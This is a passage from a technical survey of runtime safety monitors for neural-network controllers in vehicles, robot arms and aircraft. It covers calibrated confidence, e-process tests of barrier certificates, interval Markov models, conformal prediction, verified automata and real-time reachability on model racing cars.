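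For the underwater vehicle, the product was only 0.02 better than the position-and-heading monitor alone. That is weak evidence that combining the monitors helped, because there were just 194 runs and predictions within a run resemble one another. The Bayesian estimate separated safe from unsafe moments far better, but its probabilities were less accurate.

On this vehicle, cautious calibration at λ = 0.8 lowered the product's CCE from 0.18 to −0.08, so the product no longer overstated safety at any level. It also raised the ECE from 0.11 to 0.31, which would mean many more false alarms at the same threshold. The researchers did not choose a threshold or connect a fallback controller, so the study gives no rates of missed or false alarms for a working system.

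### The mountain car

The mountain car is a standard exercise for learning controllers. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first drive up the opposite slope to gather speed. A run succeeded if the car reached the top within 110 steps. The hill had one of two gradients, and the proof covered only the gentler one. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor errors were among those the proof covered, and the other tested the motion model against the last six observations.

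This study gives firmer evidence that combining monitors helps, with 2,002 runs and about 196,000 predictions. The product's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the single monitors, and its calibration error was about half of theirs.

Conservative tuning failed here, as setting λ to 0.8 left the product's CCE at 0.18 and increased its ECE from 0.13 to 0.22. Squaring the product did not help either, though the researchers had expected it to be more cautious. They traced the fault to the motion-model monitor, which had become more cautious on average but less cautious in its outputs above 0.9. Overconfidence does the most harm at those outputs, because high confidence would keep the neural network in control. Logistic regression did become more cautious, with a CCE of −0.24, but it needs the joint data. The researchers suggest treating such a confidence as an early warning and leaving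 the final decision to something else.

### Risk rates and lookup tables

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework from Vanderbilt University that combines monitor outputs using a diagram of how accidents develop. The diagram includes threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and barriers that stop a threat from becoming a collision. Suppose threats arise twice a minute, the neural controller handles 90% of them, and automatic emergency braking handles 80% of the rest. The collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 a minute, and the chance of a collision within one minute is 1 − e^(−0.04), or about 3.9%.

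Simulations provide an estimate of each barrier's success rate under current conditions, such as rain or a blurred camera. If a barrier failed in k of n simulated cases, its estimated success rate is 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). ReSonAte multiplies failure probabilities, so it underestimates the collision rate when heavy rain disables both the camera and the radar, unless the estimates already account for rain.

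In 608 simulated drives, the estimated rates rose with the number of collisions, though the estimates were too high at rates above one collision a minute. The team also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle. When a thruster lost power, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed the thrust. Hartsell and colleagues call this result preliminary.

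They also measured the overhead, which Ruchkin and colleagues did not. The risk calculation took 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supplied its inputs, mainly a neural network that detects unfamiliar images, raised the time per cycle from 24 ms to 217 ms and GPU memory use from 47% to 87%. A car at 20 m/s travels almost 4 m in the added time. The multiplication in confidence composition also takes almost no computation, so the particle filter and ModelGuard would account for nearly all of the overhead.

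*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023), which shares four authors with the earlier confidence framework, moves most of the computation to before deployment. It divides the states of a simulated pair of water tanks into small intervals. A model checker calculated the probability of staying safe for ten steps from each of 51,005 combinations of state and command, which took about 24 hours on a server. At run time the monitor looks up these probabilities and weights them by how likely each state is. For example, if there is a 0.7 probability that the tanks are in a state with a safety probability of 0.99, and a 0.3 probability that they are in a state with a safety probability of 0.6, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.87.

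In 500 test runs, 74 of which ended with an empty or overflowing tank, the ECE was 0.0025 and the AUC was 0.87. The tanks are a much easier case than a vehicle with learned perception because the form of their sensor noise was known. The method's theorem requires a model that never overestimates safety, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this for a perception model estimated from data. The 2025 paper *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* applies calibrated safety estimates to systems that steer from images.

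Someone still has to identify the assumptions to monitor. Zheng and colleagues propose using foundation models to draft candidate monitoring rules from requirements, contracts and the counterexamples that verification produces, then formally checking the rules before use.

### False alarms that accumulate

Calibration describes the confidence at a single moment, but an alarm sounds the first time the confidence falls below a threshold. Each additional check can trigger a false alarm, so longer runs are more likely to have one, as with the taxiing monitor. If the confidence fell below the threshold at 1% of checks on a healthy vehicle, and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18% after 20 checks and 95% after 300.

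Ordinary statistical tests have the same weakness. They fix the number of observations in advance. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that checking after each observation and stopping when the result looks significant increases the rate of false discoveries. The paper recommends e-processes, a form of statistical evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it. In October 2026, Cao, Wu and colleagues applied e-processes to an assumption of a safety proof in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*.

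### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state of a system and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x).

Together, these conditions mean the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. For example, if a quantity starts at 0.16, is never negative and does not rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 16%.

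In one of the paper's test systems, for example, the state is a single number x, which is safe between −1 and 1. The next state is (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x(1 − x²), where ξ is random and uniform between −1 and 1. If B(x) = x², the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², because the average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. This is never more than x² in the safe region, so a run that starts at 0.4 leaves the region with a probability of at most 0.4² = 0.16.

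For more complicated systems, engineers train a neural network to act as B. They can construct the network so that it meets the first two conditions. The third depends on how the system moves, so it may hold on the training data but fail elsewhere, or stop holding when the surroundings change. The monitor tests this third condition because it remains unproved.

### Betting against the certificate

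*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis. An e-process extends this over time. It starts at 1 and is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the bettor stops.

Here the hypothesis is that B does not rise on average. At each step the monitor chooses a stake λ, observes the new state, and updates the evidence M:

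M(new) = M(old) × [1 + λ × (B(new state) − B(old state))].

A rise in B increases the evidence and a fall reduces it. The stake may depend only on past observations, and it may not exceed 1/B(old state). Since B can fall no lower than zero, this cap keeps the evidence from becoming negative. With a stake fixed at 5 for illustration:

| Step | B | Change in B | Factor | Evidence M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
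| 0 | 0.10 | | | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | +0.02 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +0.03 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.18 | +0.05 | 1.25 | 1.42 |

The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm. For α = 5% the threshold is 20, so four steps like these are far from enough to trigger the alarm. If the third condition holds, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. This bound holds however often M is checked and however long the run lasts.

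Always betting the maximum makes M equal to the current B divided by its starting value. If B started at 0.10, that monitor would raise an alarm only when B reached 2, but safety is guaranteed only while B is below 1. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust the bet to recent changes in B, betting more after steady rises and nothing after a period of decline. This preserves the accumulated evidence while B is falling.

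### What the guarantee covers

The 5% limit applies to one run, during which the controller and the certificate must not change. The evidence resets to 1 for each run, so 100 runs with a valid certificate could produce five false alarms on average. To keep the risk of any false alarm over 100 runs at 5%, engineers would have to set α to 0.05% for each run, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and slows detection. The monitor also needs the actual state at each step, and Cao and colleagues leave partly observed systems to future work.

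The test has no corresponding guarantee against missed alarms. It raises an alarm only after enough evidence has built up against the certificate, and the vehicle can drift into danger before then. Some of that delay comes from allowing a check at any time. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that when the schedule of checks is known in advance, a test designed for that schedule can detect an effect more readily.

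The threshold can also change during the run. A patient monitor starts with a higher threshold that falls to 1/α by the end, and it keeps the 5% limit. An impatient monitor starts with a lower threshold, which weakens the guarantee, and the setting used in the paper raises the limit from 5% to 13.6%.

An engineer who wants only an alarm could use the same approach instead of multiplying the confidences. Two tests, each with α = 2.5%, have a combined false-alarm probability of at most 5%, whether or not the assumptions are independent. Each assumption would need a quantity known not to rise on average while the assumption holds, and neither underwater monitor provides one.

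### Valid certificates, broken ones and a robot arm

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on small simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each. With valid certificates and α = 5%, the constant threshold produced false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% and 79% of starting states, respectively, compared with only 18% and 24% when always betting the maximum.

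In one of the invalid cases, a disturbance meant the certificate no longer applied, but no run became unsafe. With the patient setting, 47% of runs still raised an alarm. These alarms were correct, but stopping the system would not have prevented any unsafe runs. In the other case, 43% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

The largest test used a simulated robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe. Locking the arm's joints when an alarm went off reduced that number to 19, and reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10. In most of the missed cases,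 the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps (about two seconds), before the evidence had reached the alarm threshold.

For this test the researchers set α to 10% and used the impatient threshold, for which the theorem limits false alarms to at most 27% of runs. No false alarms occurred in 30 runs without a fault, but that is too few runs to rule out a true rate of almost 10%. With the constant threshold, which keeps the 10% guarantee, 40 of the 180 faulty runs became unsafe, compared with 19 with the impatient threshold.

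Evaluating the certificate and updating the evidence took 0.43 ms per step on average, less than 1% of the 50 ms between the arm's commands. This was measured on a server, is not a worst case, and excludes the time needed to obtain the state. The certificate used 134 exact values from the simulator, including the position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

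## A landing aircraft that predicts collision risk from a learned model

The robot-arm monitor needed the exact position of every object from the simulator. A landing aircraft has much less information about the vehicles on the ground. Its camera may show a truck beside the runway when the truck is already crossing, and even a perfect camera could not show where the truck will go next. A monitor could compute every position the truck could reach, or it could estimate how likely the dangerous ones are. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its monitor predicts violations using a probabilistic model learned from simulated runs.

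### Risk, given the observations so far

Let π be the true sequence of states up to now. Its risk r(π) is the probability that the system will violate its requirement within the next h steps, where h is the horizon. The monitor receives only a trace τ of observations, and many different state sequences could have produced it. It therefore averages their risks, weighting each sequence by its probability given the trace:

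R(τ) = Σ Pr(π | τ) × r(π).

The alarm sounds when R(τ) exceeds a chosen threshold. Skurka and colleagues use the term "ideal monitor" for a monitor that computes this average from the true probabilities. An ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular run, because a safe run and a dangerous one may produce the same trace.

A hidden Markov model supplies the probabilities for predicting collision risk. It has a set of states, a probability for each move between them, and a probability for each observation in each state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Researchers also fit Markov models to the behaviour of language-model agents.

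In a small example, a truck is either waiting beside the runway or on it. At each step, a waiting truck enters the runway with probability 0.1, and a truck on the runway stays there with probability 0.6. The camera reports a truck on the runway 80% of the time when one is there and 10% of the time when the truck is waiting. The monitor has to predict whether the truck will be on the runway at the next step, so the risk is 0.1 if the truck is waiting and 0.6 if it is already on the runway.

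Forward filtering keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every observation. Suppose the truck is known to be waiting at first, and the camera then reports it on the runway:

1. Move one step ahead. The truck is now waiting with probability 0.9 and on the runway with probability 0.1.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance of the camera's report in that state. This gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
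3. Divide by the sum, 0.17. The truck is waiting with probability 0.53 and on the runway with probability 0.47.
4. Average the risks: 0.53 × 0.1 + 0.47 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34.

A second report of a truck on the runway would raise the risk to 0.50, while a clear image would lower it to 0.15.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Nobody knows the true probabilities at a real airport, so engineers have to estimate them from runs. Suppose the simulated runs contain 20 moments at which the truck was waiting, and it entered the runway after one of them. An ordinary hidden Markov model would set the probability of entering to 1/20 = 0.05 instead of the true 0.1. After the camera's first report, the model would estimate the risk as 0.21 instead of 0.34, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would fail to raise the alarm.

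An interval hidden Markov model stores a lower and an upper bound for each probability. The bounds start close to 0 and 1, and the learning method updates each bound b with the rule

b(new) = (n × b + k) / (n + N),

where N is the number of new visits to the state, k is the number of times the move in question followed, and n is the weight of the earlier evidence. If the new data conflict with the current intervals, the method uses a smaller n, so that the new data count for more. With starting bounds of 0.01 and 0.99 and n = 10, the 20 visits give an interval of about 0.04 to 0.36. A further 180 visits, 18 of which lead onto the runway, narrow it to about 0.09 to 0.14.

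The monitor then outputs the highest risk that any probabilities inside the intervals would produce.

| Probability that a waiting truck enters | Estimated risk after one report |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (true value) | 0.34 |
| 0.05 (single estimate, 20 visits) | 0.21 |
| 0.04 to 0.36 (interval, 20 visits) | 0.56 |
| 0.09 to 0.14 (interval, 200 visits) | 0.40 |

If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the true model is one of those the monitor considers, so the maximum risk it computes is at least the true risk. Skurka and colleagues call such a monitor cautious. Where data are scarce, it tends to raise false alarms rather than miss real dangers.

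The argument also requires the learned model to have the same states as the real system. The researchers prove only that the intervals converge to the true values as the number of samples grows without limit, so after a finite amount of training, an unlucky sample could still leave a true value outside its interval.

The monitor unrolls the model along the trace and uses a model checker to find the worst choice of probabilities at each step, because there are too many combinations to try one by one. Its running time grows polynomially with the length of the trace.

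### Simulating where the estimate is poor

Random simulation produces a lot of data about common situations and little about rare ones, where the intervals stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore alternate learning with conformance tests. For each sample trace, they compute the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow. In the truck example, the range after one report is 0.17 to 0.56 with 20 visits and 0.32 to 0.40 with 200. If the average width of these ranges exceeds a limit, the method starts new simulations from states that the traces with wide ranges lead to, updates the intervals and tests again.

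This needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so recordings of real flights would not be enough. On one robot benchmark, refinement produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but on the smaller landing benchmark it made little difference.

### Landing and evasion tests

In the landing benchmark, an aircraft descends while vehicles move across the runway, and the monitor receives noisy reports of their positions. The smaller version has 1,170 states. The monitor observes 15 steps and estimates the risk of a collision in the next 25. In the evasion benchmark, one robot observes the position of another that it could collide with. Both benchmarks are Markov models, so the researchers could compute the ideal monitor for comparison, but this also favoured a method that learns Markov models.

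When the learner had all the state variables, the interval monitor missed fewer alarms than the ideal monitor at every threshold on all but the largest benchmarks. It can do this because it overestimates the risk, but its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The ordinary Markov monitor underestimated the risk for almost half the traces on one evasion benchmark, though usually only slightly. On a benchmark designed to contain regions that simulations rarely reach, it rated some high-risk traces as low-risk.

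A regression monitor and a conformal monitor, which both learn from data without a model of the states, were less accurate. The conformal monitor was designed for systems whose future is fully determined by their present state, so this comparison is weak evidence against conformal methods in general.

The interval monitor also did worse when the researchers withheld some of the state variables. On a version of snakes and ladders used as a simple check, it underestimated the risk of some traces and missed more alarms than the ideal monitor at some thresholds. This result matters beyond the game because any model of a real airport will leave out something that affects the traffic.

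Runs on the largest landing benchmark, with 21,520 states, did not finish within the 12-hour limit. On a version with 10,760 states, none of the methods produced a monitor close to the ideal one. Skurka and colleagues suspect that learning stopped too early and that violations were too rare in the data.

They report times for an evasion benchmark with 2,161 states, traces of 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps:

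| Monitor | Training | One risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval Markov model | 110 s (220 s without refinement) | 20 ms |
| Ordinary Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Conformal | 345 s | 1.6 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |

The conformal monitor ran on a graphics processor and the others on a server's main processor. The interval monitor was not optimised for speed, and no worst-case times are reported. An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 1.4 m in 20 ms, so the delay would hardly affect a decision to abort a landing. However, traces in the larger landing benchmarks contain 125 observations, and the work of unrolling the model grows with each one, whereas a forward filter for an ordinary Markov model only updates its latest probabilities.

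### A margin for prediction errors

Conformal prediction works with any predictor, however complicated, and needs no model of the states. It adds a margin based on the predictor's errors in earlier runs. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to requirements in signal temporal logic. This logic combines conditions with time limits and assigns each run a number, the robustness ρ, that measures how well the run satisfies the requirement. If an aircraft must stay above 750 m for the next two seconds, ρ is its lowest altitude in that period minus 750. A positive value means the run satisfies the requirement.

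The method has four steps:

1. A neural network predicts the rest of the run, and the monitor computes the robustness ρ̂ of the predicted run.
2. Before deployment, engineers compute the error R = ρ̂ − ρ for each of K calibration runs, which were not part of the network's training data. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort the errors and set the margin C to the p-th smallest, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, and the brackets mean rounding up.
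4. During operation, the monitor judges a run safe only if ρ̂ > C.

The guarantee is Pr(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ. It holds because the error of a new run is equally likely to have any rank among all K + 1 errors, so the probability that it is one of the p smallest is at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. The guarantee still holds if the predictor is poor, but C is then large, which causes false alarms.

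For a simulated F-16 fighter, Lindemann and colleagues used 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%, so C was the 5,397th smallest error. The error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor judged safe was safe.

They also tested an indirect method, which puts a margin around the predicted altitude at each of the 200 time steps. It can show which part of a requirement is likely to fail, but it must divide δ among all the steps. The formula for p therefore requires at least 3,999 calibration runs for a finite margin, compared with 19 for the direct method. In a test on a simulated car, with only 200 calibration runs, they evaluated the direct method alone.

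*Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) uses a learned model to map the current state directly to a range of robustness values, without first predicting the run. Conformal prediction then adjusts the range. The method avoids simulating many possible futures during operation and adds very little overhead. But engineers must retrain the model whenever the requirement changes, whereas Lindemann and colleagues can keep the same predictor.

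### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over all runs, including those where the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor labels only one run in ten safe, δ = 5% still allows half of the runs labeled safe to be unsafe. The guarantee also covers only a single check at a time fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly gives the monitor more chances to be wrong, as with the underwater vehicle's alarms.

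A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for a rare kind of behaviour. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car at a junction where turning left or right is safe and driving straight on is not. If 90% of cars turn and the predicted range is always right for them, it can be wrong for half of the cars that drive straight on and still be right for 95% overall. The researchers use a generative neural network to produce possible futures, sort these by manoeuvre, and calibrate each group separately. Each manoeuvre then has its own guarantee, but engineers need enough labelled calibration runs of every manoeuvre, including the rare ones.

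Engineers can also calibrate on unsafe runs alone, which limits missed alarms directly. Feldman, Harp and colleagues did this in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) for simulated test flights where sideways acceleration could become too high. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead and compares the prediction with earlier safe and unsafe runs. They calibrated it on 50 unsafe runs so that the probability of a missed alarm stayed below a limit chosen by the user. With 50 runs, the lowest limit the formula supports is 1/51, or about 2%.

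In tests on 500 runs for each of ten calibration sets, the share of missed warnings stayed within the limit. A simpler score, the predicted acceleration itself, separated safe from unsafe runs at least as well, but it only works when the safety limit is easy to write down. The warning time is the weaker part of the design, because people need roughly 0.25 s to react to a simple signal, which would leave a pilot almost no time to abort the manoeuvre.

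### When the new run is different

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probability. Independent runs from one simulator with fixed settings are exchangeable. Successive moments of a single flight generally are not, and neither are simulator runs and flights of a real aircraft that behaves differently from the simulator. Engineers call such a difference between calibration and use a distribution shift.

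In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show that a small change in speed can reduce a monitor's coverage below its target. They calibrated the monitor on simulated drones with a reference speed of 6, then tested it at 5.9. The ordinary conformal margin no longer reached the intended 80% coverage.

The repair assumes that the shift changes the probability of any event by at most ε. To keep the failure rate below δ after the shift, engineers must calibrate the monitor for a failure rate of at most δ − ε. In one test, with 500 calibration runs, δ = 20% and ε = 17.2%, the margin rose from the 401st to the 487th smallest error. Coverage recovered, but the verdicts became more pessimistic. If ε is as large as δ, the margin becomes infinite and the monitor can never classify a run as safe. The estimated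 shifts in the drone tests ranged from 7.7% to 21.7%, so with δ = 5% the monitor would have been unusable after a speed change of less than 2%.

Engineers also have to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from runs of the changed system, but such runs may not exist before deployment. Their direct check took an average of 45 ms for a swarm of five drones and 94 ms for ten, excluding the neural network's prediction time. One of two more interpretable versions took 3.1 and 7.8 seconds for the same swarm sizes, which would be too slow for most alarms.

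Another repair reweights the calibration data. If a type of run is twice as common in deployment as in calibration, each example of it counts twice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate these weights when learning temporal-logic rules from data. The method needs a small set of runs from deployment, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the weights are.

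Adaptive conformal inference corrects the margin during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the update rule as

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t)),

where α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate used to set the margin at step t, λ is a learning rate, and err(t) is 1 if the last prediction fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the margin, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.005. One error thus cancels nine correct predictions, which holds the long-run error rate near 10%.

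The margin adapts only after an error, so a long-run average is little help if the first error is a crash. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that after a series of severe violations, the system can move away from safety faster than the margin adapts. It proposes an algorithm that accounts for the cost of violations.

Adapting a model during use or adding a monitor does not guarantee that the underlying assumption holds. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examined a deployed safety mechanism for forecasting models that adapt and monitor themselves during use. In tests with three models and five public data sets, the mechanism's guarantee failed because the exchangeability assumption did not hold.

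### An automaton proved to miss no unsafe trace

Markov monitors calculate probabilities during operation, but engineers can do this work beforehand if the model is known exactly. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) shows how to build a finite automaton that, like the taxiing monitor, only has to look up its next state after each observation. A proof shows that, among traces up to a fixed length, the automaton raises an alarm on every one whose risk is above a threshold and on none whose risk is below it.

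The example is a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor detects a dry road but cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. After one dry reading and one icy reading, the risk that the car is off the road is 1/10. After a second icy reading, it is 13/22, or about 59%. For a risk threshold of 25% and traces of up to three readings, a correct monitor can therefore raise an alarm whenever the last two readings are icy, without computing any probabilities.

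For larger models, a learning algorithm called L* builds the automaton from queries about whether particular traces should cause an alarm, which forward filtering can answer. Once there are enough answers to construct a complete automaton, a verifier searches for a trace on which it gives the wrong verdict. L* uses any such trace to improve the automaton.

The verifier cannot check every trace separately, because one benchmark has about 10²² of them. It treats a trace as a plan, runs the model against it, and restarts the run whenever the model produces an observation that differs from the plan. Only runs that match the whole trace reach the end, so the probability of ending in danger equals the risk of that trace. An existing tool, PAYNT, then searches for a plan that shows the automaton is wrong.

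This search can take a long time. Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking a monitor is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. For a version of the icy-road model with only three states, one check took less than a second for traces of up to 10 readings and about 21 minutes for traces of up to 25. The slowest check among their selected results took 82 minutes.

Random testing can overlook rare traces. When the researchers replaced the verifier with up to 100,000 random samples per check, 6 of the 38 learned monitors missed alarms. Learning with the verifier was also sometimes faster. Allowing either verdict for traces whose risk falls between two thresholds made the automata two to five times smaller.

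For a small landing model with 128 states, the final automaton has 394 states and 12,608 transitions. At two bytes per transition, the table would occupy about 25 kB. Proving that the automaton misses no unsafe trace took 21 minutes, and proving that it raises no false alarms took 8 minutes.

These proofs cover traces of up to 10 observations, far fewer than the 125 in the larger landing benchmarks of Skurka and colleagues. "Unsafe" is defined by the threshold, which is 30% for this automaton, so a trace with a 20% risk of collision correctly raises no alarm. The method treats the model's probabilities as exact, so if engineers learned them from too few runs, the automaton would reproduce the underestimates that the intervals were meant to prevent.

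## Model racing cars that compute reachable states before each deadline

Unlike the landing monitor, which estimates how likely a collision is, a reachability monitor computes every state that the system could enter within the horizon, provided that disturbances stay within stated limits. If none of those states is unsafe, no collision can happen in that time. The computation is heavy, so engineers traditionally did it before deployment. But in experiments published in 2022, a group at Vanderbilt University ran it twenty times a second on model racing cars steered by neural networks.

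### One step with intervals

Suppose a car on a straight track is between 0 and 0.1 m from the start, and its speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. The motor setting is constant, but friction and slopes can change the speed by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The monitor computes where the car could be 0.1 s later:

1. The disturbance can add or remove at most 0.05 m/s, so the speed stays between 0.85 and 1.15 m/s.
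2. A car that starts at 0 m covers at least 0.085 m, and one that starts at 0.1 m covers at most 0.115 m. The car therefore ends the step between 0.085 and 0.215 m.

Throughout the step, the position lies between 0 and 0.215 m and the speed between 0.85 and 1.15 m/s. These two intervals form a box that contains every possible state. The box is slightly too large, because no car can travel at 1.15 m/s for the whole step, and the true position limit is 0.2125 m. The computation may overestimate the box, which can cause a false alarm, but must never underestimate it, because the monitor could then miss a collision. The monitor repeats the step from the new intervals until the boxes cover the horizon.

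### Refining until time runs out

The Vanderbilt program first divides the horizon into ten steps. If time remains, it halves the step length and starts again. For the car above and a horizon of 1 s, with an obstacle at 1.47 m, the first three passes give these results:

| Step length | Boxes | Furthest position | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 10 | 1.475 m | touched |
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1.463 m | clear |
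| 0.025 s | 40 | 1.456 m | clear |

A single pass in which no box touches the obstacle shows that the car cannot reach it, because the boxes contain every reachable state. If a box does touch the obstacle, the boxes may only be too coarse, so it is worth recomputing with smaller ones. Boxes at every precision would touch an obstacle at 1.44 m, because the car could travel 1.45 m.

Each pass uses twice as many boxes as the one before and takes about twice as long. Before starting another pass, the program estimates how long it will take, adds a margin, and stops if the total exceeds the time left.

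### Four learned controllers on the track

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale car with a camera, a laser scanner and a small Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer. The controller issued a steering command every 50 ms, and the monitor had 25 ms of that to compute the reachable states. The computation covered the next 1 s, which was long enough for the car to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s.

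If the boxes touched a wall or a traffic cone, the car switched to a fallback controller that steered towards the widest gap. It returned to the learned controller only after 25 safe control periods, or 1.25 s, to prevent rapid switching.

Two of the learned controllers were neural networks trained to imitate a path-following program, one from camera images and the other from laser readings. The other two were trained with rewards for progress around the track. One of these was also a neural network, and the other multiplied each laser reading by a weight. None of the four was trained with cones.

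The 1,440 simulated runs, each up to a minute long, had 93 collisions, 53 of which involved the imitation controllers at the highest speed. The 80 runs on the real car, without cones, had no collisions. The table shows how much of the time the learned controller controlled the car when there were no cones.

| Learned controller | Simulation, 0.5 m/s | Simulation, 1.5 m/s | Real car, 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
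| Camera, imitation | 94% | 53% | 12% |
| Laser, imitation | 99% | 44% | 24% |
| Laser, reward-trained network | 50% | 9% | 26% |
| Laser, reward-trained weights | 69% | 31% | 21% |

In the real runs, the fallback drove 74 to 91% of the time, so the clean record is mostly evidence about the fallback. The learned controllers drove worse on the real car than in simulation, but Musau and colleagues mainly blame the track, most of which was less than 1 m wide. The monitor assumes that the car holds its current steering command for the whole second. If a car moving at 1 m/s points 30° away from the direction of the track, the monitor therefore predicts that it will move half a metre sideways and hit a wall, even if its controller is about to straighten it.

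Without this assumption, the monitor would have to predict the network's later commands, which for the camera network means predicting the images it would receive. Musau's dissertation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022) also proposes a controller that uses the reachable states to plan its own commands.

### The same monitor with other cars

In a longer study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) added moving opponents to the simulation. The monitor computed a reachable set for each opponent, on the assumption that the opponent would keep its speed and direction for the next second, and treated any overlap with the learned car's set as unsafe. The fallback drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped within 0.5 m of an obstacle.

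The researchers tested three steering controllers in 12 settings, with five one-minute runs in each. Adding up their published collision rates gives these totals:

| Steering controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

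The monitor prevented most collisions for the first two controllers but made the gap follower worse. With the monitor running, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at 0.5 m/s against two opponents, a setting where it had none without the monitor. The paper does not explain this. The opponents also drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into the gap follower's car after the fallback slowed or stopped it.

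### Trading horizon, precision and deadline

In both studies, a longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions in follow-up simulations. In the longer study, it also significantly increased the use of the fallback. The reachable set widens faster than the horizon grows. On the straight track, the car's possible positions span 0.8 m after 1 s and 2.5 m after 2 s. At the same step length, doubling the horizon also doubles the number of boxes, which leaves time for fewer refinements.

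More precision reduces only the error that the boxes add. In the example, halving the step halves that error, but even perfect precision would leave the 0.8 m caused by the unknown starting state and the disturbance. On the real car, raising the time limit from 10 to 25 ms let the program complete about two more passes on average, but the learned controllers' share of the driving did not rise consistently. This suggests that most alarms came from walls the car could reach while holding its command, so finer boxes could not remove those alarms.

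Uncertainty about the car itself had a much larger effect. Musau and colleagues varied the uncertainty in the constants of the monitor's motion model and measured the total area of the boxes. With exact positions from the simulator, an uncertainty of 45% increased the area from 2.9 to 48 and reduced the camera network's share of the driving from 80% to 38%. When the car had to estimate its own position, the area rose from 10 to 2,443 and the network's share fell from 77% to less than 2%.

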